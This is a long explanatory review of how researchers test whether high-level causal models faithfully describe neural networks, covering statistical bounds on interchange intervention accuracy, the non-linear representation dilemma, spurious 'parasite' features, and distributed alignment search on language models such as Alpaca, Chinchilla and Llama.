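Published scores often come from a few thousand interventions, with no indication of how much chance affects them. Asiaee treats each score as an estimate of an average over all the inputs and interventions that researchers could have sampled. If every test result lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers fix the number of tests n in advance, then with 95% probability the estimate is within

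√(ln(40) / 2n)

of the true average. This is about 0.043 for 1,000 tests. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 18,400 tests.

The formula fails if researchers check the score repeatedly and stop when it looks good, because each check is another chance to stop on a score that is good by luck. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give a range after every test, with a 95% chance that every range contains the true average. This lets researchers check the score at any time and stop for any reason.

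One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a proposed value of the true average. If the proposed value is right, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so we can reject the value if that happens. When the results vary little, as they do for an accurate model, wrong values are easy to bet against and the range narrows quickly.

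In Asiaee's experiments, the betting method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than a more cautious confidence sequence. One experiment reduced a layer of a handwritten-digit recognition network from 512 units to 256. Interchange interventions swapped each remaining unit with 10% probability. The best reduced network agreed with the original in about 99% of tests. The betting method needed 64 tests to confirm that this network's true score was at least 90%, while the cautious method needed 1,141. The betting method was similarly quick on circuits in GPT-2.

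When Asiaee raised the swap probability from 10% to 50%, agreement for the same reduced network fell from 99% to 69%. The first number measures faithfulness under mild disturbances and the second under severe ones, so a paper that reported only one would give a misleading picture. With severe swaps, the score also depended on the measure of disagreement. One setup scored 0.67 when Asiaee compared the chosen digits and 0.58 when he compared the probabilities of all ten digits. With mild swaps, the choice of measure made no detectable difference.

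Researchers can also mislead themselves by testing many high-level models and reporting the best one. If they test 20 bad models, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A simple correction allows each model only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. Interpretability researchers may search through hundreds of candidate circuits, so this correction can matter more than the number of tests.

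This kind of guarantee applies to the score, not to the explanation. Asiaee notes that the method can't determine whether a metric captures the right idea of a mechanism. It would estimate IIA very precisely even for a high-level model whose middle step is wrong. A model confirmed to be right at least 99% of the time could also still be wrong in up to 1% of cases, including the ones that matter most.

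### Learned models and new conditions

For high-level models learned from data, *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* proves that the average abstraction error is no larger than a linear function of the training objective, so better training lowers the limit on the error. The proof assumes that every learned function is Lipschitz, which means that its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs.

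Such a limit may be too loose to help with a deep network. When functions feed into one another, the factors by which they increase an error can multiply. If each of 32 steps could double an error, the whole sequence could increase it by a factor of 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The actual error might be tiny, but the limit wouldn't establish that. The result also limits only the average error over the chosen distribution of interventions, so it doesn't rule out a rare failure.

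A high-level model can also become less accurate when conditions change. For example, a model of a language model's reasoning that was tested on short English questions may be less accurate on long legal documents. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, look for alignment maps that stay accurate after such changes. They consider all probability distributions within a set distance of the one in the data. Their method, DiRoCA, chooses the map with the lowest average error over interventions under the worst of those distributions.

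They also prove a limit on the worst error for alignment maps that are linear. Let m be the mismatch between the two models in the original conditions, r_H and r_L the largest allowed shifts in the high-level and low-level data, and s the most that the map can stretch a change. The worst average squared error is then no more than the average over interventions of

(m + r_H + s × r_L)².

If m is 1, both shifts are 0.5 and s is 2, the limit is (1 + 0.5 + 1)² = 6.25, compared with an error of 1 when nothing shifts. A map that amplifies small changes is therefore risky even if it fits the original data well.

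DiRoCA's benefit varied across experiments. On heavily distorted images of coloured digits, its error was 48 at its best setting and 215 at the setting its theory recommended, while the same method without protection against shifts had an error of about 22,200. On battery-manufacturing data, the corresponding errors were 268, 297 and 320, but each varied by roughly 150 between test runs, so the improvement is much less impressive. In simulations with linear relationships, the protected method was slightly less accurate when conditions did not change.

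Felekis and colleagues already knew the causal graphs and which interventions corresponded across models, and their systems were much simpler than a language model. Their method for choosing a safe distance also becomes impractical with many variables, because halving the distance generally takes about 2^d times as much data, where d is the number of variables in the larger model. That is 64 times as much data for a simulation with six variables and about 10^1,233 times as much for a single layer of 4,096 units.

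### States that no input produces

Some interventions create activations that no input could produce, and researchers disagree about whether a high-level model has to predict the results. In the benchmark's example, a middle variable can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, but inputs only produce 0 and 2. The system switches its output on when the variable is at least 2. A high-level model that sets the threshold at 1 gives the correct output for every input, but the wrong one if someone sets the variable to 1. Méloux and colleagues count this model as faulty, but someone who only wanted to explain the system's ordinary behaviour could reasonably call it faithful.

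Physical systems often rule out some interventions. Beckers and colleagues doubt that it is meaningful to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant, so the ideal gas law doesn't have to predict the outcome. A computer can set a neural network's activations to any values, so researchers have to choose which interventions the high-level model must predict.

Tests that push a system into states it would not otherwise reach can reject good models. When Méloux and colleagues added noise to the unmapped variables in this example, the noise sometimes pushed the system into the same unreachable region, which raised the correct model's error and made it harder to tell apart from the faulty one. The severe swaps in Asiaee's experiments may have had a similar effect. Exchanging half the units between two images of digits can create a pattern that no image would produce,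 so the drop from 99% to 69% may partly reflect how the network handles such patterns.

Interchange interventions reduce this problem but don't remove it. Each copied value comes from a real input, but it may be combined with values that don't occur alongside it in any real input. If researchers copy "the city is Tokyo" from one prompt and leave "the country is France" in place, the network processes a combination that may never have occurred in training.

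Testing a high-level model only on ordinary states doesn't show whether it can predict the effects of artificial activations. Researchers can report separate scores for interventions that copy activations from real inputs and for those that create artificial ones. A model that scored 99% on the copied activations and 70% on the artificial ones could be good enough to predict how the network answers normal prompts, but not what would happen if someone altered the network's activations directly.

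## If some mapping always exists, what does a perfect score show?

IIA and the other scores based on causal abstraction depend on an alignment map, and researchers usually search for the map that gives the best score. If the search has enough freedom, a perfect score may come from the map and show little about the network. Philosophers faced the same problem when they tried to define when a physical object carries out a computation.

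### Rocks that run programs

Under an early definition, an object runs a program if we can map its physical states to the program's states so that they follow one another as the program requires. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose a program switches a traffic light from red to green to amber and back to red, while a rock warms from 20.0 to 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees. If we map the first and last temperatures to red, the second to green and the third to amber, the rock runs the program by this definition. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because a similar mapping exists for almost any object and almost any program.

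David Chalmers answered with a stricter definition, which Geiger and colleagues call a compelling response. Each component of the program's state must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. A real traffic-light program also specifies what happens when a pedestrian presses a button, and the rock has no part that would respond correctly.

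Causal abstraction similarly requires the mapping to hold under interventions. Philosophers had presumed that such requirements would defeat the triviality arguments. A 2025 theorem shows that they don't, unless researchers also limit the alignment map.

### Every algorithm fits every network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves the theorem for alignment maps that can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. Any high-level model that solves a task then fits any network that meets five assumptions:

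| Assumption | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with prompts or digital images |
| No lost inputs | In every layer, different inputs produce different activations |
| Reachable outputs | From every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output |
| Enough room | The network can give each high-level variable a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer |
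| Correct answers | The network solves the task |

The fit is perfect, which means that the network gives the predicted output after every interchange intervention. The proof builds the map one layer at a time. We can follow the idea on the version of the equality task with 81 possible inputs, in a layer where a researcher wants to find the variable "the first pair matches":

1. Each input has its own pattern of activations, so the pattern identifies the input. The map rewrites the pattern as a new list of numbers, each of which identifies the input by itself.
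2. The researcher picks one of these numbers to stand for the variable. Anyone who knows the input can work out whether its first pair matches, so the number always contains the right value.
3. An interchange intervention copies that number from the source run into the base run. The result is a mixture, in which one number identifies the source and the others identify the base. No ordinary run produces it.
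4. To continue the run, the researcher has to turn the mixture back into activations. Since no input produces the mixture, the map can send it anywhere. The proof sends it to activations from which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts.

With 81 inputs, the map needs an entry for each of the 81 × 80 = 6,480 mixtures of two different inputs. The map is in effect a lookup table of the high-level model's predictions, and the network does little more than turn a chosen set of activations into an output.

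The proof treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. A computer that stores each activation in 16 bits can give it only 65,536 values, so no single activation can take a different value for every possible prompt. The theorem therefore shows what unrestricted maps allow in principle. Experiments are needed to determine whether anyone can find such maps for real networks.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, and the thirteen-unit equality network shows what happens without it. That network's first hidden layer has four zeros as its activations for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). In the high-level model whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, with (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base, copying that variable from (1, 1, 0, 0) should change the answer to false, while copying it from (0, 0, 0, 0) should leave it true. But the two sources have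 identical activations in this layer, so the network must give the same output both times. No alignment map for this layer, however complicated, can make the first-object model fit.

So a network that discards information rules out some high-level models. Language models may rule out few this way, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also proves that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost certainly keeps every input distinct in every layer.

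### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, because a map can't correct a network's ordinary answers. Without an intervention, applying the map and then its inverse changes nothing. But researchers calculate IIA after an intervention, when the map can change the network's output. A network that fails the task can therefore still get a high score, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports experiments in which this happened.

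The experiments compared three kinds of map. With an identity map, researchers leave the units as they are and search for the best group of units for each variable. With a linear map, they rotate or reflect the whole layer before doing the same search. The third kind is a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations but never merges two points, so researchers can always run it backwards.

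On the equality task, the first network had three layers of 16 units and answered more than 99% of cases correctly after training. With linear maps, the model with two pair variables scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones. With the reversible network as the map, it scored close to perfect in every layer. Any evidence that the network compares each pair early and combines the results by the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of more than 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality.

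The first-object model stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. Further tests suggested that the activations contained the first object's identity and that the reversible network was too small to use it. So even this failure is only weak evidence that the trained network works in some other way.

The larger experiments used Pythia, a family of language models published for research, and a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Here the giver is Kristi, the second person named, so the right answer is the first, Juana.

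Only the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the reversible maps fitted the high-level model to all sizes, including the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters. With random weights, the fit was perfect at every size. For the two smallest models, the fit was somewhat worse after training than before, perhaps because training had compressed their activations into fewer directions and made the names harder to recover.

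The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. A reversible map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect score at every stage, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. The linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

A perfect score from the eight-layer map therefore shows only that the activations contain enough information about the prompt and that some activations lead to each answer. It doesn't show that the model identifies the indirect object in the proposed way, or even that it can identify it. The linear map's scores were much closer to what the model could do, but the paper gives no formal reason to trust them more. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may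 do part of the task itself.

### Is control the same as explanation?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still define implementation as abstraction-under-translation, even with no limit on the map. Even a very complicated map gives a researcher real control, because they can use it to set "the first pair matches" to false and get the output that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues read the theorem as a method for building such controls.

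But they say that some true claims of this kind explain little. Perfect control would probably satisfy someone who cared only about one fixed list of inputs to one network. Researchers nearly always want more, because they observe only a small sample of a network's behaviour, want to know how it will behave after further training, and study tasks that have no complete list of cases. A good explanation should therefore predict what the network will do with new inputs.

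Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who solves the equality task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed when arrows that point up or down replace the faces, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, that explanation of how she solves the task is wrong or holds only for faces.

The Pythia experiments support this reply. The reversible maps worked on sentences outside their training data, but their scores fell sharply when the sentences also contained new names. The maps had captured something about particular names, not a general way of telling the giver from the receiver.

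Geiger and colleagues also stress that the maps are hard to find, and say that reversible networks could not learn them. Reversible networks did fail on the first-object model, but one with eight layers learned the map for indirect object identification.

Testing on new inputs rules out maps that work like lookup tables, but not maps that contain a general rule. For example, in the equality circuit that checks the first pair but never uses the result, a map creates the missing second-pair variable by comparing that check with the final answer. If the circuit still handles arrows correctly, this comparison works for arrows too, and the three-gate model predicts every interchange. The model therefore passes any generalisation test that the circuit passes, even though the circuit never compares the second pair separately.

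With this reply, researchers no longer have to decide which maps count as implementation, but they do have to decide which maps belong in an explanation. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the best maps will use features "native to how the system works". They expect these to differ between kinds of system and task, but don't offer a test for whether a feature is native.

The theorem also implies that if any invertible map is allowed, nearly every large network has a high-level model that passes every interchange test, and has one for every algorithm that solves the task. The existence of such a model therefore doesn't help anyone understand the network. The claim that a faithful high-level model exists is informative only if it specifies which maps are allowed.

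### Several explanations for one network

Even strict limits on the map may allow more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual tests in interpretability single out one explanation. They trained networks on tasks that combine a few true-or-false inputs, and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate. One network computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two hidden layers of three units and one output unit, which gives 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections and at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sub-networks, few enough for a computer to try them all.

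They tested two strategies that interpretability researchers use. One begins with a place in the network: researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its units compute. The other begins with an algorithm and searches for units that play the part of its variables, using IIA as the test. Neither gave a unique answer:

| Strategy | Is the place unique? | Is the algorithm unique? |
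|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | No, many circuits reproduced the behaviour without error | No, one circuit had several consistent interpretations |
| Choose an algorithm, then locate it | No, one algorithm fitted several groups of units with an IIA of 100% | No, different algorithms fitted the same network with an IIA of 100% |

Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the "exclusive or" network, and both fitted perfectly in several places. The search matched variables to groups of units without rotating the activations or transforming them nonlinearly, so stricter limits on the mapping would not have prevented the result.

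We can build a network by hand that shows how this happens. Its first layer has one unit for "at least one input is on", one for "both inputs are on" and a copy of the first input. From these, the second layer computes one unit for "only the first input is on" and one for "only the second input is on". The output is on if either of those two is on. One high-level model has the variables "at least one input is on" and "both inputs are on", and its output is on if the first is true and the second is false. Another has the variables "only the first input is on" and "only the second input is on", and its output is on if either is true. Each variable has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of base and source, and each model has 64 more when its two variables take their values from separate sources. Both models predict the network's output in every case.

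These two explanations are compatible because they describe successive stages of one computation, and a longer model could include both. More than one model can score perfectly, so a perfect score can't justify calling any of them *the* algorithm. This matters most to someone who wants to predict what the network will do after a change that neither model covers, such as further training.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic response, which is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps control it, even if it isn't unique. For readers who still want uniqueness, they suggest stricter criteria or combining several kinds of test.

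*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers reporting such results state what quantity they measured, what interventions they performed, and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. For example, if the tone of a text always changes together with its topic in the data, no analysis of that data can separate a "tone" variable from a "topic" variable. Separating them would take an intervention that changes one without the other. In this framework, switching off a circuit and seeing a behaviour disappear shows an effect on the tested prompts, but it doesn't show that the behaviour has no other mechanism.

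### When do two explanations mean the same thing?

Some of the variety is harmless. Swapping the labels "on" and "off" for a unit changes how its rule is written, but not the network or its predicted behaviour. Zaghw and colleagues prove more generally that if two alignments divide the activations into the same blocks, and group the values of each block in the same way, they can differ only in the names of the high-level values.

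Their main theorem allows any reversible recoding inside a block, so two separately trained networks may store the same variable in different coordinates and still share a high-level model. Recoding that mixes blocks can sometimes be harmless too. Suppose a high-level variable records whether two bits in a block differ. Flipping both bits whenever a third bit in another block is on leaves the variable unchanged, because the two flips cancel.

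Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the theorem with autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. The data came from four known factors, and each autoencoder stored them in two blocks. The researchers translated a change to one factor into an edit of a block in a reference autoencoder, then transferred the edit to others trained separately. Only four of the ten other autoencoders reconstructed the data well enough to include. In those four, the edited outputs had an error of at most 0.012, compared with a cutoff of 0.01 for ordinary reconstruction.

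The experiment is encouraging, but the researchers used known factor values to decide what each block stood for, and the autoencoders' structure matched how the data was generated. The theorem shows which changes preserve causal meaning, but it assumes that the high-level model is exact and the blocks are already known, so it can't establish whether a newly found block has causal meaning.

### False variables with linear maps

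Reversible networks can fit almost anything, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting researchers to linear maps is not a sufficient safeguard. The paper describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a layer, one that separates inputs by some property and one that changes the output. Copying the joined variable from one run to another then makes it seem that the property controls the output.

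Their example is a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". Suppose someone adds a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Let it be −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Another direction determines the verb, and suppose it is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones. An alignment map can rotate these two directions by 45 degrees, which gives the new coordinates

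u = (gender + number) / √2 and v = (number − gender) / √2.

If we now copy u from "the woman" into "the man" and leave v alone, the verb becomes plural:

| Run | Gender | Number | u | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.06 | 0.35 | is |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.35 | −1.06 | is |
| Base, with u from the source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | are |

The model does not follow a rule that women take plural verbs, and its gender unit does nothing. The intervention seems to confirm such a rule because the rotation turned a difference in gender into a change in number.

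Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can do this whenever the two directions exist, the property separates the inputs cleanly enough, and the inputs within each group lie close enough together. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers pure rotations. They then looked for such variables in real language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, which rotate the layer and then stretch or skew two of its coordinates.

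In Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, a map of this kind made gender control the verb, without anyone adding a special unit. Nobody would believe that gender controls the verb, so this result does little harm. The second case, in Llama-3.1-8B, is more worrying. This model has about 8 billion parameters and gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. A published benchmark had proposed a variable for "carry the one", which rotations had failed to find but the more flexible maps found. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions of this kind often worked.

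Further tests suggested that this variable was also false. Sutter and colleagues moved prompts around the two-dimensional plane found by the map. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while the perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. They then repeated the test on a genuine variable, whether the subject is singular or plural. In that case, prompts already lay in the region that matched their verb, and a single direction could both separate the prompts and change the output. The carry direction could also change answers by amounts other than ten, which no correct method of addition requires.

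They then removed the two dimensions from the network. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. The model can evidently add without this variable. But the drop is more than twice the reported spread of the random removals, so the two dimensions may contribute slightly. Their contribution could also be larger than the drop indicates, because language models can compensate for missing components.

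The weakest part of the argument is the idea that two directions are unrelated. Sutter and colleagues give conditions they think are enough to show this, such as the two properties being unrelated in the data, but they don't have a complete definition. Gender and verb number meet this condition. A carry and the tens digit don't, so the case against the carry variable depends on the geometry and the removal test. Even if that variable is false, Llama may represent the carry in another way that a linear map can't capture.

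### What the restraints cost

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the elaborate lookup tables, and on Pythia the linear scores followed the model's real ability. But linear maps miss variables that a network stores in other ways, and they can't test whether a network stores its variables linearly, because using them assumes that it does. They are also more flexible than they sound. A rotation of a layer with 4,096 units has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2, or about 8.4 million, adjustable numbers. And in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can generally separate up to 4,097 prompts into any two groups, even random ones. Fitting a linear map to a few thousand prompts may therefore appear to reveal a property that isn't there.

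Researchers could instead allow any map but penalize complexity, for example by adding the number of bits needed to describe the map to the number needed to correct its errors. A map that works like a lookup table would then receive a large penalty. But it is hard to decide how heavily to penalize complexity. If a linear map scores 90% and an eight-layer reversible network scores 100%, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't determine whether the ten-point gain justifies the extra layers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* points out that researchers had the same argument about probes, the classifiers that read facts from activations, and never settled it.

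A third restraint is a control experiment on an untrained network. If the same kind of map does as well on random weights, as the eight-layer maps did on Pythia, its score on the trained network isn't evidence of what that network learned. Methods other than alignment maps need such controls too. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatically written descriptions of a network's features can score well even on random structure. But a control can only discredit a method. When a powerful map scores 100% on both networks, the trained one may still contain the variable, and researchers have to look for it with a weaker map that might miss it.

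The parasite experiments suggest trying a control on the trained network itself by fitting a rule that nobody believes, such as one in which gender controls the verb. If a kind of map can fit that rule, fitting a sensible rule with the same kind of map isn't enough evidence for the sensible rule. However, someone has to choose a suitable false rule, and fitting it doesn't show that the sensible rule is false.

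Finally, researchers can test the map on inputs that differ in kind from those used to fit it, such as new names as well as new sentences. This is the best defence against memorised pairings, but it requires more data and a decision about which differences should not matter. The map may also fail this test for two reasons: it may have memorised pairings, or the network itself may handle unfamiliar names differently. Researchers can partly separate these causes by checking the network's answers without interventions. If the network still identifies the right person with the new names, but interventions through the map no longer have the predicted effect, the map did not capture a variable that the network uses for names in general.

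## How faithful are the high-level models found in language models so far?

Most researchers who test high-level models of language models allow only linear alignment maps, because unrestricted maps can make almost any algorithm fit. Even so, a layer of 4,096 units allows too many rotations to try one by one, so researchers need an efficient way to find a good one.

### How distributed alignment search works

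Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023 and used to find the two pair variables in a trained equality network. It learns a rotation in much the same way that training sets a network's weights. Researchers propose a high-level model, pick one of its variables, and choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k, where they expect to find that variable. They then repeat five steps:

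1. Choose a base input and a source input, and use the high-level model to work out the answer to the base input if the variable took its source value.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations at the chosen place.
3. Apply the current rotation to both sets of activations.
4. Replace the first k rotated numbers from the base run with those from the source run, undo the rotation and let the network finish.
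5. Compare the network's answer with the predicted one, and adjust the rotation slightly to make the predicted answer more likely.

If R is the rotation, and M keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, the fourth step changes the activations from h_base to

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ M R (h_source − h_base).

The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed throughout. The coordinates that no variable uses should hold only activity irrelevant to the behaviour, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), ideally on pairs of inputs not used to fit the rotation.

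Trying every possible k for a layer of 1,024 units would take 1,024 separate searches. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed this step with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation. The boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates is soft at first, so coordinates near it mix values from the two runs. It sharpens during the search until each coordinate comes entirely from one run or the other.

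Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments on two small tasks. In the equality network, they could not break the "same or different" variables down into representations of the separate objects. The other task was lexical entailment, or whether one word implies another, as "puppy" implies "dog". The variable that seemed to record this relation did break down into representations of the two words. The network may therefore have stored the words at that point and worked out the relation later, despite the high-level model's perfect score.

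### One comparison in a 7-billion-parameter network

Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an amount lay between two prices, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly. The researchers compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly.

| What the high-level model represents | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
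|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the price range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits together, as one item | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the question in the base prompt is whether $0.50 is between $1.30 and $8.55, so the right answer is no. The question in the source prompt is whether $3.50 is between $2.00 and $6.00. If we copy the value of "above the lower limit" from the source into the base, the first two high-level models predict yes, because $0.50 is also below $8.55. Alpaca usually gave the predicted answer after such interventions.

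The first two high-level models are compatible, since the second only adds a variable for the upper limit. Their scores slightly exceed Alpaca's accuracy because an interchange sometimes corrects a mistake. When Wu and colleagues used only prompts that Alpaca answered correctly, the two-limit model scored 0.88, so about one interchange in eight failed for reasons the model doesn't explain. The model scored 0.71 on prompts that Alpaca got wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on those prompts and narrowly misses the right answer, but the two-limit model can't explain these errors because it always gives the right answer.

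Several checks make it unlikely that the search alone produced the result. The same method fitted the midpoint and whole-range models much less well. In an untrained network of the same design, the best alignment scored 69%, close to the 66% from always predicting the most common answer, and it fell to 0% on new kinds of prompt. However, the search found a direction that made the untrained network favour the words "dog" and "give", which shows that a large network contains some usable directions by chance.

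The published figures come from the best of three runs, at the best layer and token position, so they are probably a little high. In successful runs, each variable took up 5% to 10% of the layer, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. One dimension is enough to store a true-or-false value, so the interventions may have copied other information too. *Parasite Features* shows that even rotations and other linear maps can fit spurious features, so a high score from such a map is not conclusive.

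Wu and colleagues called their work a first step, and later researchers have used DAS on other tasks and newer networks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, applies DAS to test whether Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months.

### What happens when the prompts change?

A high-level model is more useful if it still works on prompts unlike those used to find it. Wu and colleagues fitted the lower-limit variable on prompts with a range of $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it on a range of $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. For the two-limit model, adding irrelevant text before the instruction lowered the IIA from 0.86 to 0.83. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" also gave 0.83. That change affected the pattern of scores mainly in Alpaca's last few layers, which select the output words.

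Another study had more trouble with changes of format. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) investigated how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, turns its knowledge of the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the letter A, B, C or D, but not how it knows the answer. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family can hardly produce the right letter. It scored 26% when it had to give the letter, against 25% for guessing, while Chinchilla scored 68%.

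Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one MLP, which processes each token separately. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each of these 5,200 components directly raised the score of the correct letter at the end of the prompt. Just 45 components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one prompt into another recovered most of Chinchilla's performance on six selected topics.

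Some of these components, the "correct letter" heads, looked for the label of the correct answer and copied it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues described them with a short program:

1. Give each option a number that records its place in the list.
2. Get the number of the correct option from earlier layers.
3. Find the label with that number.
4. Raise the score of that letter.

For ordinary questions, three dimensions were enough to represent the place in the list without reducing performance. Changing the punctuation or removing the opening sentence made little difference. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to half of the loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct letter less probability. So the heads represent something like "second item in the list", but also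 something specific to the usual letters.

With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing. This is weaker evidence against the high-level model, because Chinchilla did the task badly with numbers. Lieberum and colleagues call their program correct only to a first approximation. They also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects overall.

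Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used changes of format to test whether high-level models are useful. They asked whether causal variables inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct could predict which of its answers to unfamiliar prompts would be wrong. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, copies the activations that represent a variable in the new prompt into several prompts that Llama has already answered correctly. If the results match the high-level model's predictions, Llama is probably using the known mechanism on the new prompt, so its answer is more likely to be right.

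The researchers compared this method with two others. One measures confidence by the probability Llama assigns to its own answer. The other trains a classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt, regardless of their causal role. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the confidence method, the table gives the best of the four versions tested.

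| Task and change | Confidence | Classifier on the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object identification, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts about cities and other entities, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions, added distraction | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
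| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried, and its average score was 13.84% higher than those of earlier methods. This is stronger evidence than a high IIA alone, because the variables helped predict something the researchers had not used to find them.

Counterfactual simulation had the largest advantage over confidence on tasks with a clear step-by-step solution. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, confidence did better, scoring 0.810 to counterfactual simulation's 0.785. Those questions range from law to algebra and share little except their format, so the high-level model covers only a small part of what Llama has to do. The method of checking the answer also mattered. On the new currency format, a simpler version that compared the first few output tokens scored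 only 0.624, no better than confidence.

Representations with higher IIA were generally better at predicting the network's errors, but not always. Some representations in early layers had high IIA but predicted errors poorly on unfamiliar prompts. Huang and colleagues think the network computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. A variable can therefore play a real causal role in the network and still be of little use for predicting where the network will fail.

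### Different high-level models for different inputs

An IIA of 70% might mean that a high-level model is slightly wrong on every input, or that it is exact on most inputs and useless on the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explored the second possibility in GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters). They trained it to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible prompts.

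DAS found the three numbers stored separately up to layer 4, but only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, a high-level model that adds the first two numbers first did better than one that starts with another pair, but none of these models was accurate on all prompts. The network seemed to move from one step to the next at different layers for different inputs.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined several high-level models and assigned each prompt to the one that fitted it. Prompts that no model fitted went to a trivial model, which is always faithful but explains nothing, because it leaves open how the network computes the answer. They called the share of prompts assigned to the other models the *strength* of the explanation, and looked for the greatest strength at each level of IIA.

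The trade-off is clearest in a second task, in which 64 prompts ask for the truth value of a logical expression. No single model reached an IIA of 100% on more than about half of the prompts. One combination of models did so on 75% and another on 88%. When the researchers accepted an IIA of 80%, every candidate covered all 64 prompts, so they could not use that threshold to tell better explanations from worse ones.

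Combining models was almost certain to increase coverage, because the procedure starts with the single model that covers the most prompts and then adds others. The procedure also assigns prompts to models based on which interventions worked, so it does not provide a rule for deciding in advance which high-level model applies to a new prompt.

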